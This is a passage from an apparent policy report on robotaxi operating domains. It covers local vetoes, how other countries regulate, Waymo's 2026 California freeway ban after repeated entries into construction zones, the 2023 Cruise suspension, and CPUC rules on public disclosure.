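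The case for local control is that cities deal with the problems robotaxis cause. A stalled car blocks city buses and forces fire engines to go around it. Cities also know which streets flood and when a stadium empties. They already license taxis, which do the same work, so it is odd that a taxi in San Diego needs local permission and a driverless car does not.

The main argument against a local veto is that trips cross city boundaries. When the CPUC set up the paid program in 2020, it declined to give cities a veto because that would create a patchwork of local rules. A ride from San Francisco to San José passes through a dozen or so cities, and any one of them could block the route. A veto could also protect existing businesses from competition. The MTS regulates taxis and named harm to the taxi industry as one of its three objections, so it is hard to be sure the agency would have used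 a veto only for safety.

Local consent can work in a limited form, as it does at airports. The CPUC already requires a company to obtain an airport's permission before offering paid driverless rides there. Baker's decision opens airports to the free driverless pilot on the same condition, and requires the safety plan to address airport-specific risks. For each further airport, a company may simply attest that its existing plan covers the risks. This avoids the patchwork problem because an airport's refusal affects only service at that airport. San Francisco's taxi drivers wanted a moratorium on commercial service at airports but did not get one.

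The legislature has given local governments the power, from 2028, to fine companies up to $10,000 if their cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The fines don't let a city keep cars off a street in advance, but they give companies a reason to avoid streets where obstructions are likely. However, $10,000 is a small sum for a company of Waymo's size.

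Staff told the San Diego protesters to take their policy arguments to the CPUC's open rulemaking on driverless passenger services. The 2025 order that proposed this rulemaking lists its preliminary issues under three headings: business partnerships, operations, and program administration. The subheadings include shared rides, unaccompanied minors and airports, but not local control. Anyone can still raise local control in comments, and several parties have. Still, the cities have some reason to feel that they are being sent from one forum to another.

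A sensible compromise would let a city propose limits for particular places and times, such as a rail crossing at rush hour, and require the DMV or the CPUC to accept them or explain why not. That would address the MTS's strongest complaint without letting any city close a regional route or protect its taxis from competition.

### Who draws the boundary elsewhere

Most other jurisdictions also separate approval of the vehicle from approval of the service. They differ in whether anyone outside the company must approve the area. The table shows what each set of rules requires in 2026.

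| Jurisdiction | Who sets the boundary | Evidence required | Can hours or areas be a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company proposes; the DMV approves | Safety case, test miles, passenger plan | Yes, both |
| Arizona | The company | Written statement, plan for police | Not as part of the authorization |
| Texas | The company | Written statements, plan for first responders | The state can restrict an authorization later |
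| Germany | The company proposes; an authority under state law approves | Federal vehicle permit, then review of the area | Yes |
| European Union | The manufacturer defines the ODD; member states control local use | Documents, audits and tests | Yes, under national rules |
| UN regulations | The manufacturer, within the regulation's limits | Documents, audits and tests | Road type and speed; local service is left to countries |
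| United Kingdom | Ministers, through the authorization and the service permit | Proof of safe and lawful driving, operator checks | Yes, both |
| China | Mainly city governments | Road tests in stages | Yes, both |

**Arizona** authorizes driverless operation by statute, on two conditions. According to Smith and Wansley, the company must give the state's public safety department a plan for how police can deal with the cars, and must acknowledge in writing that the cars meet federal standards and state registration and insurance rules. In the same statement, the company must affirm that the system can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition. The state has no specific power to set its own safety standards for driving systems, but it can suspend a vehicle's registration if the vehicle is mechanically unsafe and endangers people. For paid rides, the company follows Arizona's ride-hailing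 law, except the parts that make sense only for a human driver.

**Texas** used to be about as permissive, and in 2017 it barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, added a state authorization for companies that carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. Companies still self-certify, attesting to much the same things as in Arizona, including that the car can reach a minimal risk condition, and the Texas DMV does not approve a map. But the department can now restrict, suspend or cancel the authorization if the cars endanger the public.

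**Germany** has come closest to giving the operating area its own legal status. Under its 2021 law on autonomous driving, the federal motor transport authority issues an operating permit for the vehicle, and an authority designated under state law approves a *defined operating area*, the public roads on which that vehicle may drive itself. The vehicle needs both approvals before it may do so. These are roughly California's D and A, with a different agency responsible for each. The law also requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve maneuvers that it proposes.

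The **European Union** regulates the vehicle through Regulation 2022/1426. A manufacturer describes its system's ODD to a national approval authority, which examines the documents, audits the company's safety management and has the system tested. As first adopted, the regulation covered only small series, up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. An approval from one member state is valid in the others, but each state may still regulate where and how the vehicles operate in local transport, and the regulation does not require any state to set aside an area for them.

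**The United Nations** maintains vehicle regulations that many countries apply by treaty, including EU members, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems and sets part of their ODD by limiting them to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment raised its speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h. A much broader regulation on automated driving systems reached its final draft in January 2026, for a vote by the UN's vehicle forum in June. It relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring in service, and lets the manufacturer define the ODD. New regulations under the treaty take effect at least six months after the UN notifies the member countries, so this one could not have governed any robotaxi service by December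 2026.

**The United Kingdom** has the most layers of approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary authorizes a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally, and the authorization specifies where and in what circumstances it can do so. A separate permit for passenger services specifies the area, and ministers can attach conditions. If the service resembles a taxi, ministers need the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. This gives British cities the veto that San Diego wants. The government announced in 2025 that it would open the permit scheme to pilots from spring 2026 and bring the rest of the Act into force in the second half of 2027, so little is known yet about how cities use their veto.

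**China** gives the largest role to cities. The transport ministry's 2023 safety guidelines let fully automated taxis use a remote safety operator instead of one on board, but only in designated areas and with the city government's consent. They require at least one remote operator for every three cars. Cities usually move a company through stages, from a safety operator in the driver's seat to no operator on board.

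Chinese permits have restricted when robotaxis may drive as well as where. In August 2022 Baidu received permission for driverless paid service in Wuhan from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. and in Chongqing from 9:30 a.m. to 4:30 p.m. Two months earlier, California had confined Cruise's paid driverless rides to the night. No regulator seems to have published evidence that its choice of hours was safer.

### Approval by area or self-certification

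The strongest reason to approve each area separately is that a safety record from one city is weak evidence about another, so someone outside the company should check that it has done the local work. An approved area also gives the authorities a precise limit, which they can enforce without arguing about whether a car found outside it drove badly.

Supporters of self-certification answer that regulators are in no position to judge. Smith and Wansley, who don't advocate light regulation, accept that a driving system is hard to assess without watching it on the road over a long period. The difficult cases are those nobody anticipated, so they won't be in the application. Cruise obtained every permit California required, but the DMV still suspended the company in October 2023. On this view, the state should let companies start, watch them closely and act quickly. The federal government mostly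 works this way, through investigations and recalls.

American and European officials disagree about whether regulation should wait for real-world data. Smith and Wansley cite a 2022 UN resolution on road safety, which called for taking "relevant scientific evidence" into account when introducing new technology. In their account, the American delegation accepted it because they took it to mean that regulation should follow real-world data, and the Europeans accepted it because they thought regulation should come first.

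Arizona had light rules when, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Smith and Wansley suggest that regulators might have prevented the crash by asking Uber how it kept its safety drivers attentive. That criticism is fair, but it is a stronger argument for asking questions before testing begins than for approving an area. A regulator could have approved that road, in that weather and at that hour, without learning anything about the driver's phone use.

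The other drawback of approval is delay. The R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, calls the state's permitting "slow-moving and bureaucratic". If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, waiting leads to more injuries, and it's possible to estimate when the wait is worthwhile.

Suppose that a review delays a service by *T* weeks, that the cars would drive *m* miles a week in the new area, and that they would prevent *d* injuries per mile compared with human drivers. The delay then costs *T* × *m* × *d* injuries. If the review has a probability *p* of catching a fault that would otherwise injure *H* people, it prevents *p* × *H* injuries on average. The review is worth its delay when

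*p* × *H* > *T* × *m* × *d*.

A hypothetical 28-week review, about as long as the CPUC's latest, shows how much a delay can matter. All the other numbers here are invented. If the review holds up 500,000 miles of robotaxi driving a week, and that driving would prevent one injury per million miles, the delay leads to 14 injuries that would otherwise have been prevented. If a missed fault would injure 100 people before the company fixed it, the review needs a better than 14% chance of catching one to prevent more injuries than the delay causes. Few reviews of paperwork are likely to be that good. If the fault would injure only 20 people, the review would need a better than 70% chance.

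This calculation favors faster approval, but it assumes that *d* is positive, which is in dispute. Nobody knows *d* for a new area until the cars have driven there, and if it is negative, delay prevents injuries. New services also start small, so *m* is low in the early weeks and delay has the least effect then. The formula counts only injuries, so it leaves out everything the MTS complained about, such as late trolleys.

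The risk of missing a fault depends on how well someone examines the evidence, and much of the 266 days involved no examination that the public can see. 68 days passed before Waymo filed its letter, and another 78 passed between the close of the last comment period and the decision. California could save time without asking fewer questions by running the two agencies' reviews at the same time and setting a deadline for staff to decide once comments have closed.

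States can also combine self-certification with area approval, and Texas has moved some way toward that. A company could certify its system once, as it does in Arizona, and then submit evidence for each new area only on local differences, such as rail crossings, steep hills, fog, and the local fire department's radio procedures. A regulator would be better at checking a short list of differences than at judging a whole driving system again. But the company would write the list, and it might miss an important hazard.

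## Cutting the limits back after failures

Companies and regulators can narrow a domain as well as widen it. On November 11, 2026, just under a year after Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The DMV had imposed a much broader restriction in October 2023, when it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars anywhere in California.

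### Four ways a domain shrinks

The table uses the letters from the first section: A for the approved domain, S for the service area and hours, and N for what is open now.

| Step | Who takes it | What shrinks | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The company | S or N | The company, at any time |
| Federal recall | Usually the company, by filing with NHTSA | Often S, until a fix is ready | The company, once it has a fix |
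| Targeted restriction | The state regulator | Part of A | The regulator |
| Permit suspension | The state regulator | All of A | The regulator |

A pause is the quickest way to cut the limits back because the company doesn't need permission to stop, but its weakness is that the company can also resume service without permission.

A recall is a manufacturer's notice that its product has a safety defect, with a plan to fix it at no charge. Federal rules require the manufacturer to report a defect within five working days of deciding that there is one. Robotaxis don't go back to a dealer, since the company usually owns them and can send out new software.

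Some recalls don't change the operational design domain. In November 2026 Waymo filed one about intersections where police direct traffic, after one of its cars followed an officer's directions and had a collision when something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the software update before it filed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). When a fix isn't ready, a company may restrict its service until it is. In June 2026, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) recorded that Waymo had "modified the scope of vehicle operations" to restrict freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

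NHTSA does not have to approve a fix before the cars return to normal operation, although it can investigate afterward. In November it opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars over illegal passing of stopped school buses. Waymo had updated its software in late 2025 to prevent this, and Claims Journal reported that most of the violations came after the update.

Only a regulator can cut back an approved operating domain, and only where its approval was required. Arizona lets the company choose where it drives, so the state has no approved map to reduce. Waymo voluntarily stopped driving on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin after California's order.

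### Restricting part of a permit

Rules California adopted in April 2026 let the DMV, when public safety requires it, impose targeted limits on a company's fleet size and on where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department could, for example, tell the hypothetical theater-district service to run at most ten cars, or to stay off River Road in all weather, without changing the rest of its permit.

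The older rules centered on suspending or revoking a permit. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV investigated and asked the company to halve its fleet in the meantime, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Cruise agreed. If a company had refused, the DMV would have had to choose between suspending its permit and doing very little.

That choice is the best argument for partial limits. Suspending Waymo's permit over freeway roadworks would also have ended its trips on city streets, where the roadworks problem is less dangerous. A regulator that can only take drastic action is likely to wait until something terrible happens. A partial limit also lets the company keep its engineers, its income and its city driving while it works on the fault.

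The drawback is that the regulator has to know which situations the fault affects. Waymo's other November recall was about officers directing traffic at ordinary intersections, so the underlying weakness may be in handling improvised traffic control of any kind, which is most dangerous on freeways. The ban would still be sensible, given the speeds and the workers on foot, but it would not cover the whole problem. It also moves trips onto city streets, which adds back some risk because those streets have more pedestrians and crossings.

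### Waymo's first year on freeways

Waymo's first deployment permit, from 2021, covered public roads with limits up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog, according to the California DMV. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public on November 12, 2025, around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. A rider could go 45 miles down Highway 101 from near San Francisco City Hall to San José, as Police1 reported, while the rollout in Los Angeles was more gradual.

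The incidents began five months later. The table combines those in two recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports the second.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
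| April 19 | 5 | The same |
| May 18 | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 9 | 3 | Entered freeway lanes closed off with cones |

Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group, began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. That was evidently not enough, because the Bay Area incidents followed within a month. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of those cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that his car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on June 8 Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 driving systems that could use freeways without a driver.

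In the recall filing, Waymo gave two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car squeezed by a merging truck might drive through a gap between two cones because the software ranks the truck as the bigger danger.

The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority among hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures in advance and made its remote assistants better able to help a car that had driven into one. It began installing the update on June 16 and finished on June 29, four days after it began resuming freeway operations. The return became public on July 29, when *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported it. Waymo may have driven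 on freeways without public riders between June 25 and July 29, but the filing does not describe how it staged the return.

The next incidents in the recall record date from October. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, presumably three of the eight in the table. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which police drive across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. The car briefly went onto the shoulder, and a widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of it. Also on November 6, Waymo changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to the recall notice as reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

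On November 11, a DMV order restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, so even empty cars had to leave the freeways. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment, despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents. It made the order public on November 17, and Waymo announced that it had restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

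Waymo replied that the Highway 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to return. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to accept, because there were 13 incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, with a recall in between. The comparison is rough, since Waymo had more cars by the fall and the number of closures they passed is unknown, but it provides no evidence that the June fix solved the problem.

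The incidents also clustered. Seven cars running the same software may well misread the same set of cones on the same day, which seven human drivers would rarely do. A fleet like this can go weeks without an incident and then have several at one badly marked closure, so a month without incidents is weaker evidence of a fix than it would be if each car failed independently.

On November 19 Waymo filed its second freeway recall, for 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. At the end of November the company still had no final remedy, and the cars were staying off freeways in the meantime.

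### What a return would take

Before the cars can go back, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The department has not announced a timetable or how many miles or tests would be enough. Waymo can still collect evidence on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Closures are a better unit for this than miles, because most freeway miles have no roadworks. Suppose that Waymo's fleet passed 100 closures a day in October and early November, a number invented for the example. Eleven wrong entries in 40 days would then be 11 in 4,000, or about 0.3%. By the rule from the section on test miles, if cars pass *n* closures without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on their error rate is about 3/*n*. Waymo would need about 1,100 passes without a mistake to show that its cars were no worse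 than when the DMV banned them, and about 11,000 to show a tenfold improvement.

A test track would provide repetitions faster, but engineers tend to set out cones in patterns they have already thought of. Recordings of real closures, including those the cars handled wrongly, would probably be more useful. The specialists on the road also have to let the car commit to a maneuver before they intervene, to see what it would have done, which is uncomfortable near a road crew.

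### Whether a construction zone is a limit or a mistake

One way to classify the failure is that the cars left their ODD. Waymo's approved statement covers roads accessible to ride-hailing services, and a lane behind a row of cones is accessible only to the road crew. On this reading, the cars' monitoring failed to detect the exit and bring them to a safe stop.

The other interpretation is that the cars drove badly inside their ODD. Roadworks are a normal part of freeways, and Waymo's statement included freeways without excluding roadworks. Human drivers are expected to read the cones and merge. Failing to do so is a driving mistake, like running a red light, which isn't treated as leaving the ODD.

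The second reading is much more convincing. The causes Waymo gives in its own recall filing are failures to recognize something and to weigh it properly, which are driving errors. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the DMV wants proof that the cars can handle these situations "within their operational design domain". If entering a closed lane counts as leaving the ODD, a company could say the same about running a red light or entering an occupied crosswalk, and the claim that its cars are safe inside their ODD could never turn out to be false.

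The classification matters because companies state in federal crash reports whether the car was within its ODD. In one such report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), Waymo answered "yes" for a crash during a lane change on an Arizona freeway. The report doesn't mention roadworks, so it doesn't show how Waymo would classify a closed lane.

A driving error can still be a good reason to tighten a limit. Part of Waymo's June remedy did this on a small scale, by identifying planned closures so that cars could avoid them. But traffic breaks and crash cleanups aren't scheduled. If the car can't be trusted to recognize them, the smallest area a map can exclude to reliably avoid them is the whole freeway, which is why the DMV's limit is so much larger than the problem.

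### Whether the freeway approval was justified

With hindsight, Waymo's freeway approval rested on too little evidence about roadworks. The DMV lists construction zones among its examples of conditions that a manufacturer may have to disclose, but Waymo's published statement excludes only widespread snow and ice. Either the company believed its cars could handle freeway closures, or it gave the DMV a caveat that the public statement leaves out.

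Waymo's best defense is its overall record. It says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and none of the 11 incidents in the second recall led to a collision. The 95% figure is an average over all its driving, most of it on city streets, so it can be excellent even if the cars do badly in one setting. The 11 incidents are a small sample. By the same method as before, 11 entries into coned-off work areas without a collision are consistent with a collision risk as high as 24% per entry.

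The California Public Utilities Commission didn't catch the problem either when it gave the second approval, for the passenger safety plan covering Waymo's larger domain, on August 14, two months after the first freeway recall. Its staff had sent Waymo their questions, about minors and service disruptions, before the Bay Area incidents. Passengers had since ridden through construction zones, which seems a fair subject for a passenger safety review, but the DMV decides where the cars may drive.

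### Cruise in October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and so tried to move the car out of traffic. The maneuver was meant to reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling over is usually the right way to do that, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

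Cruise met the DMV the next day. The department says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage ten days later. Cruise at first insisted it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept regulators from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it.

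On October 24 the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Two days later the company stopped its driverless cars in every other city, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles so that they would stay put after a crash like this one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis still lists both permits as lost.

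The crash is weak evidence that Cruise's approved domain was too large. It happened 53 days after the CPUC let Cruise sell driverless rides across the city at all hours, a large expansion of its first overnight service, but the place, hour and weather had little to do with it. The same software could have made the same mistake on a quiet street at 3 a.m. Regulators granted the approvals without evidence of how the car behaves after hitting someone. Tests with a crash-test dummy could have supplied that evidence, but Cruise's five collisions under its driverless permit, none with injuries, could not have, and neither could 50,000 more uneventful miles.

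For the same reason, a targeted restriction would have suited Cruise badly. A fleet cap would have reduced the number of cars with the fault, but no boundary or closing time would have kept the fault off the road. The DMV also has to trust a company's account of what went wrong before it can set a partial limit. Waymo's federal filings gave dates, counts and causes, which is enough to decide that freeways should close and city streets can stay open. In October 2023 the DMV had no comparable account from Cruise that it could rely on.

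Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes 24 times in 2026, the last 11 of them after two internal restrictions and a recall, and the company kept most of its business. Cruise lost all of its business over one crash that a human driver started. The injury in that crash and the information Cruise left out explain most of the difference, though a harsher reading is that Waymo got off lightly. The difference is worth keeping because a company that expects to lose its whole permit for an honest report has a strong reason to show the regulator a video without explaining it. A company that expects to lose access to only one kind of road has more reason to tell the regulator everything, and the regulator needs that information to set the limit in the right place.

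## Telling regulators, cities and riders what the limits are

In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways but did not announce it for six days. During that time, people could still read in Waymo's approved statement that its driverless cars were allowed on freeways. A traffic engineer might have planned a ramp closure around Waymo cars that no longer used the ramp, and a rider might have counted on a 45-minute trip that now took more than two hours.

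### What California publishes

California publishes a good deal about where driverless cars may go, but the information is spread across two agencies. Companies carry passengers under one of four California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) programs, and can charge fares in the two deployment programs but not in the two pilots. The draft decision that CPUC commissioner Matthew Baker proposed on September 4, 2026, describes what is already public and what he would add.

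| CPUC program | Does the DMV post the ODD? | Does the CPUC publish it? | Under Baker's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with a driver aboard | No | No | No change |
| Driverless pilot | Yes | No | The CPUC would publish it |
| Deployment with a driver aboard | Yes | No | The CPUC would publish it |
| Driverless deployment | Yes | Yes, through the advice letter | No change |

The DMV posts the approved locations, hours, weather conditions and speeds. For companies that test with a driver, it posts only their names, because their permits let them test anywhere in the state.

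To offer paid driverless service, a company has to send the CPUC the statement and map that go with its DMV permit. The CPUC posts Waymo's maps of Northern and Southern California separately, with lighter shading for the area that the DMV approved in November 2025. The shading shows only which approval covers an area, not whether service there is more limited or planned for later.

The commission also keeps a public list of the letters that companies file. The CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* (2026) commits the agency to updating the list within 30 days of any change, so it could be a month out of date. The list marks a letter as "suspended" when staff have set it aside for further review, but the company's existing service continues. Readers who remember the DMV suspending Cruise could wrongly conclude that the company's service has been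 suspended.

### The September 2026 proposal

Baker's draft would extend public disclosure to driverless pilots and to paid service with a driver aboard. Staff had noticed that reporters, the public and local governments were strongly interested in companies' limits. Each company would submit a map, a list of cities and counties, the times of day, the road types, the weather conditions and the speed range. A company would have one business day to send an update after the DMV approved a change to its ODD.

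Waymo, Zoox, Volkswagen, Tesla and a carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called new disclosure unnecessary. They argued that the DMV already reviews ODDs and keeps them on file, so the CPUC could use the DMV's information or accept confidential submissions. Tesla added that ODDs contain trade secrets. Waymo was willing to keep telling commission staff about changes to its pilot if the information stayed confidential.

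Los Angeles, Santa Monica, San Francisco's transport agencies and airport, the California Airports Council and a taxi workers' group all wanted more openness than the companies did. San Francisco's county transportation authority asked for notice before a change took effect, and the airports wanted to receive notices themselves. Only three members of the public commented on the proceeding, and all three asked the commission to make the limits clear.

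The companies are largely right that the disclosure would duplicate the DMV's. The DMV already posts the ODD in both programs that the draft would add, and the new fields are the map, the list of cities and counties, and the road types. But road type mattered most in November, and a list of places and speeds does not show whether a car may use a freeway. The disclosure would also add little work for companies, since they would have just given the DMV the same information.

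Tesla's trade secret argument is weak for a service that is already open, because competitors can learn its hours and boundaries by installing the app. The argument is better for places that a company has not opened yet. The DMV's approval in November 2025 showed rivals that Waymo was interested in San Diego and Sacramento long before Waymo could sell a driverless ride in either. An exact weather limit might also reveal a weakness in the sensors. Baker's answer was to require only high-level fields, not the technical information behind them. The DMV already publishes most of those fields, so little of that information is still secret.

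Tesla had not joined the programs it was arguing about. In a statement reproduced in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, the CPUC said that a charter permit is different from an autonomous vehicle permit, and Tesla had only a charter permit. The commission's disclosure rules for autonomous vehicles therefore do not apply to Tesla's Bay Area cars, and Baker's draft would not change that.

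Companies' views on disclosure also depend on whose information would be disclosed. According to Electrek (2026), a trade publication often critical of Tesla, Waymo pushed for broader reporting requirements in the same proceeding, while Tesla said it would be burdensome to extend quarterly reports to services that use Level 2 systems. Waymo already files those reports, so the extension would mostly have affected Tesla.

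The draft would require companies to disclose only A, the approved domain. A company would not have to report closing half of its service area, S, or shutting down for a storm. The deadline runs from the DMV's approval, so a city could find out about an extension after the first cars had arrived. It is also unclear whether an order like the freeway ban would count as a "DMV-approved modification". That question would not arise for Waymo's paid driverless service, because the draft leaves that program to the advice letter process, which companies use to expand.

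The commission has since voted to let robotaxi services serve airports. The vote was unanimous and took place on December 3, according to *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？* (驾驶美学, 2026), an AI-generated guide for first-time riders. *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) gives the count as 5–0. In September Baker had proposed that a company wait for written approval from CPUC staff. Hale reports that the commission dropped its own approval step, though the airport still has to agree. According to another AI-generated article, *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), a company now gets the airport's consent and then emails the commission.

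The commissioners evidently changed the airport terms, so they may have changed the disclosure terms too. The September text is good evidence of what Baker wanted, but confirming that the six fields and the one-day deadline became law requires checking the adopted decision.

Under the draft, staff would also publish the airports' written authorizations, although Tesla and Zoox had opposed publishing them. The service workers' union, SEIU, wanted much more, including the contracts and a separate public ODD for each airport. Publishing the contracts seems excessive because they may include prices, but an airport is one of the places where a separate map would be most useful. A traveler needs to know which curb to stand at, and the airport's boundary doesn't show that.

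### San Diego on two maps

A robotaxi company's approved area can differ from its service area for months. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, listed 18 counties in Waymo's approved area and thought it unlikely that robotaxis would appear in all of them right away. Even in San Diego, the company's first priority, the approved map would have been an inaccurate guide to the service for most of the year.

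| Date | Approved domain in San Diego | What a member of the public could book |
|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2025 | The DMV approves the area | Nothing |
| August 14, 2026 | The CPUC approves paid driverless rides | Nothing yet |
| September 2 | No change | Rides for some of the people who had signed up |
| October 14 | No change | Rides for anyone, in part of the city |
| November 11 | The DMV removes all freeways | Rides on city streets only |
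| Mid-November | No change | The same, in a service area 80% larger than at the opening |

The last two rows show that, within a few weeks, Waymo's service area grew to include more neighborhoods while its approved domain shrank to exclude the freeways that connect them to the rest of the city. An outline of the service area would have shown only the added neighborhoods. The CPUC's map would have shown neither change, because it shows the area that the DMV approved in 2025 and does not distinguish between types of road.

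Both maps are correct: the approved map shows whether a car had permission to be on a certain street, and the service map shows where people can get a ride. When a company announces an approval, readers may think that service has opened. The August headlines that Waymo could "start rides" in San Diego encouraged this mistake.

### What cities learn

Under the DMV's 2026 rules, companies must tell local authorities the ODD, the roads the cars will use, the start date, and the days and times of operation. A city can use this information to warn its fire stations and bus depots, and to check whether any of the roads have a trolley crossing or a long-running construction project.

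The notice covers only what the company plans to do, but after the blackout of December 2025, San Francisco mostly wanted to know what the cars had done. The city made its case in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

City records contain 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, but that figure isn't directly comparable, because a quarter of the city's reports involved more than one car and many two-minute stops would have bothered nobody. The city believes its own count is far too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency and 911 dispatchers handled about 40% more calls than on an average day.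 Transit controllers also mentioned more blocked vehicles aloud than anyone wrote down. Seven of the written reports describe Waymo cars blocking transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending service stops new rides but does not clear the cars already on the street. A suspension notice is enough for riders, who can call a taxi, but fire captains also need to know which streets are blocked.

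Waymo gave the CPUC more detailed information about the stops but claimed it was confidential, so the city cannot see where each stop happened or how long it lasted. San Francisco asked the commission to reject such claims for stops on public roads, and to have companies tell local authorities, on request, the number, duration and location of stops. It also wanted companies to consult cities on emergency plans, test the plans in joint exercises, and update them as fleets or service areas grow. Ride-hailing companies have litigated similar confidentiality claims for more than a decade, and the city wants the commission to decide early which kinds of data are public by default.

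There are reasons not to publish every stop, but they don't justify withholding the long ones. Waymo has pointed out that evaluating the stops would take expert manual review, and a raw list would mix cars waiting in ordinary traffic with cars blocking an ambulance. Exact locations and times could also show where particular passengers were going. But a car that blocks a street for 15 minutes does so in public view, and a list of those cases, with the time and nearest intersection, would leave out most ordinary congestion. It would still let a city notice, for example, that cars tend to get stuck beside a depot near a fire station.

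Cities also need to pass information to companies, and this has not always worked. On the night of the blackout, the city messaged companies at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to avoid the area around a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car blocked the avenue anyway, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with the company. California's newer emergency geofencing rules are meant to prevent this.

San Francisco observed that companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending. This is a good reason to make disclosure a condition of the permit. Otherwise, a city gets less help once hundreds of cars are on its streets than it did before the service opened.

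### What riders learn

Robotaxi riders get most of their information from the app, which outlines the service area, S, and quotes a wait and a price when they enter a destination. The quote comes closer to N, what is open now, because the software has to find a permitted route before it can offer a car. When the outline and the quote disagree, the quote is the better guide. For example, a rider inside Tesla's Houston service area who was quoted 40 minutes for a two-block trip could tell that walking would be faster.

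An outline of the service area cannot show which roads inside it the cars avoid, as the passenger on the 70-minute Cybercab trip in Austin found. When the freeways closed to Waymo's cars, the 45-mile ride from San Francisco to San José would have gone from 45 minutes at 60 mph to two and a quarter hours at an average of 20 mph on city streets. If the outline stayed the same, riders could not have learned this from the map. Adding "no freeways" under the map would be an easy way to warn them.

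Fixed hours are easier to explain than weather limits. When Tesla invited its first Austin riders in June 2025, it told them the operating hours, said airports were excluded, and warned that bad weather could limit or stop the service. Riders could not tell from this warning whether a steady drizzle would count as bad weather.

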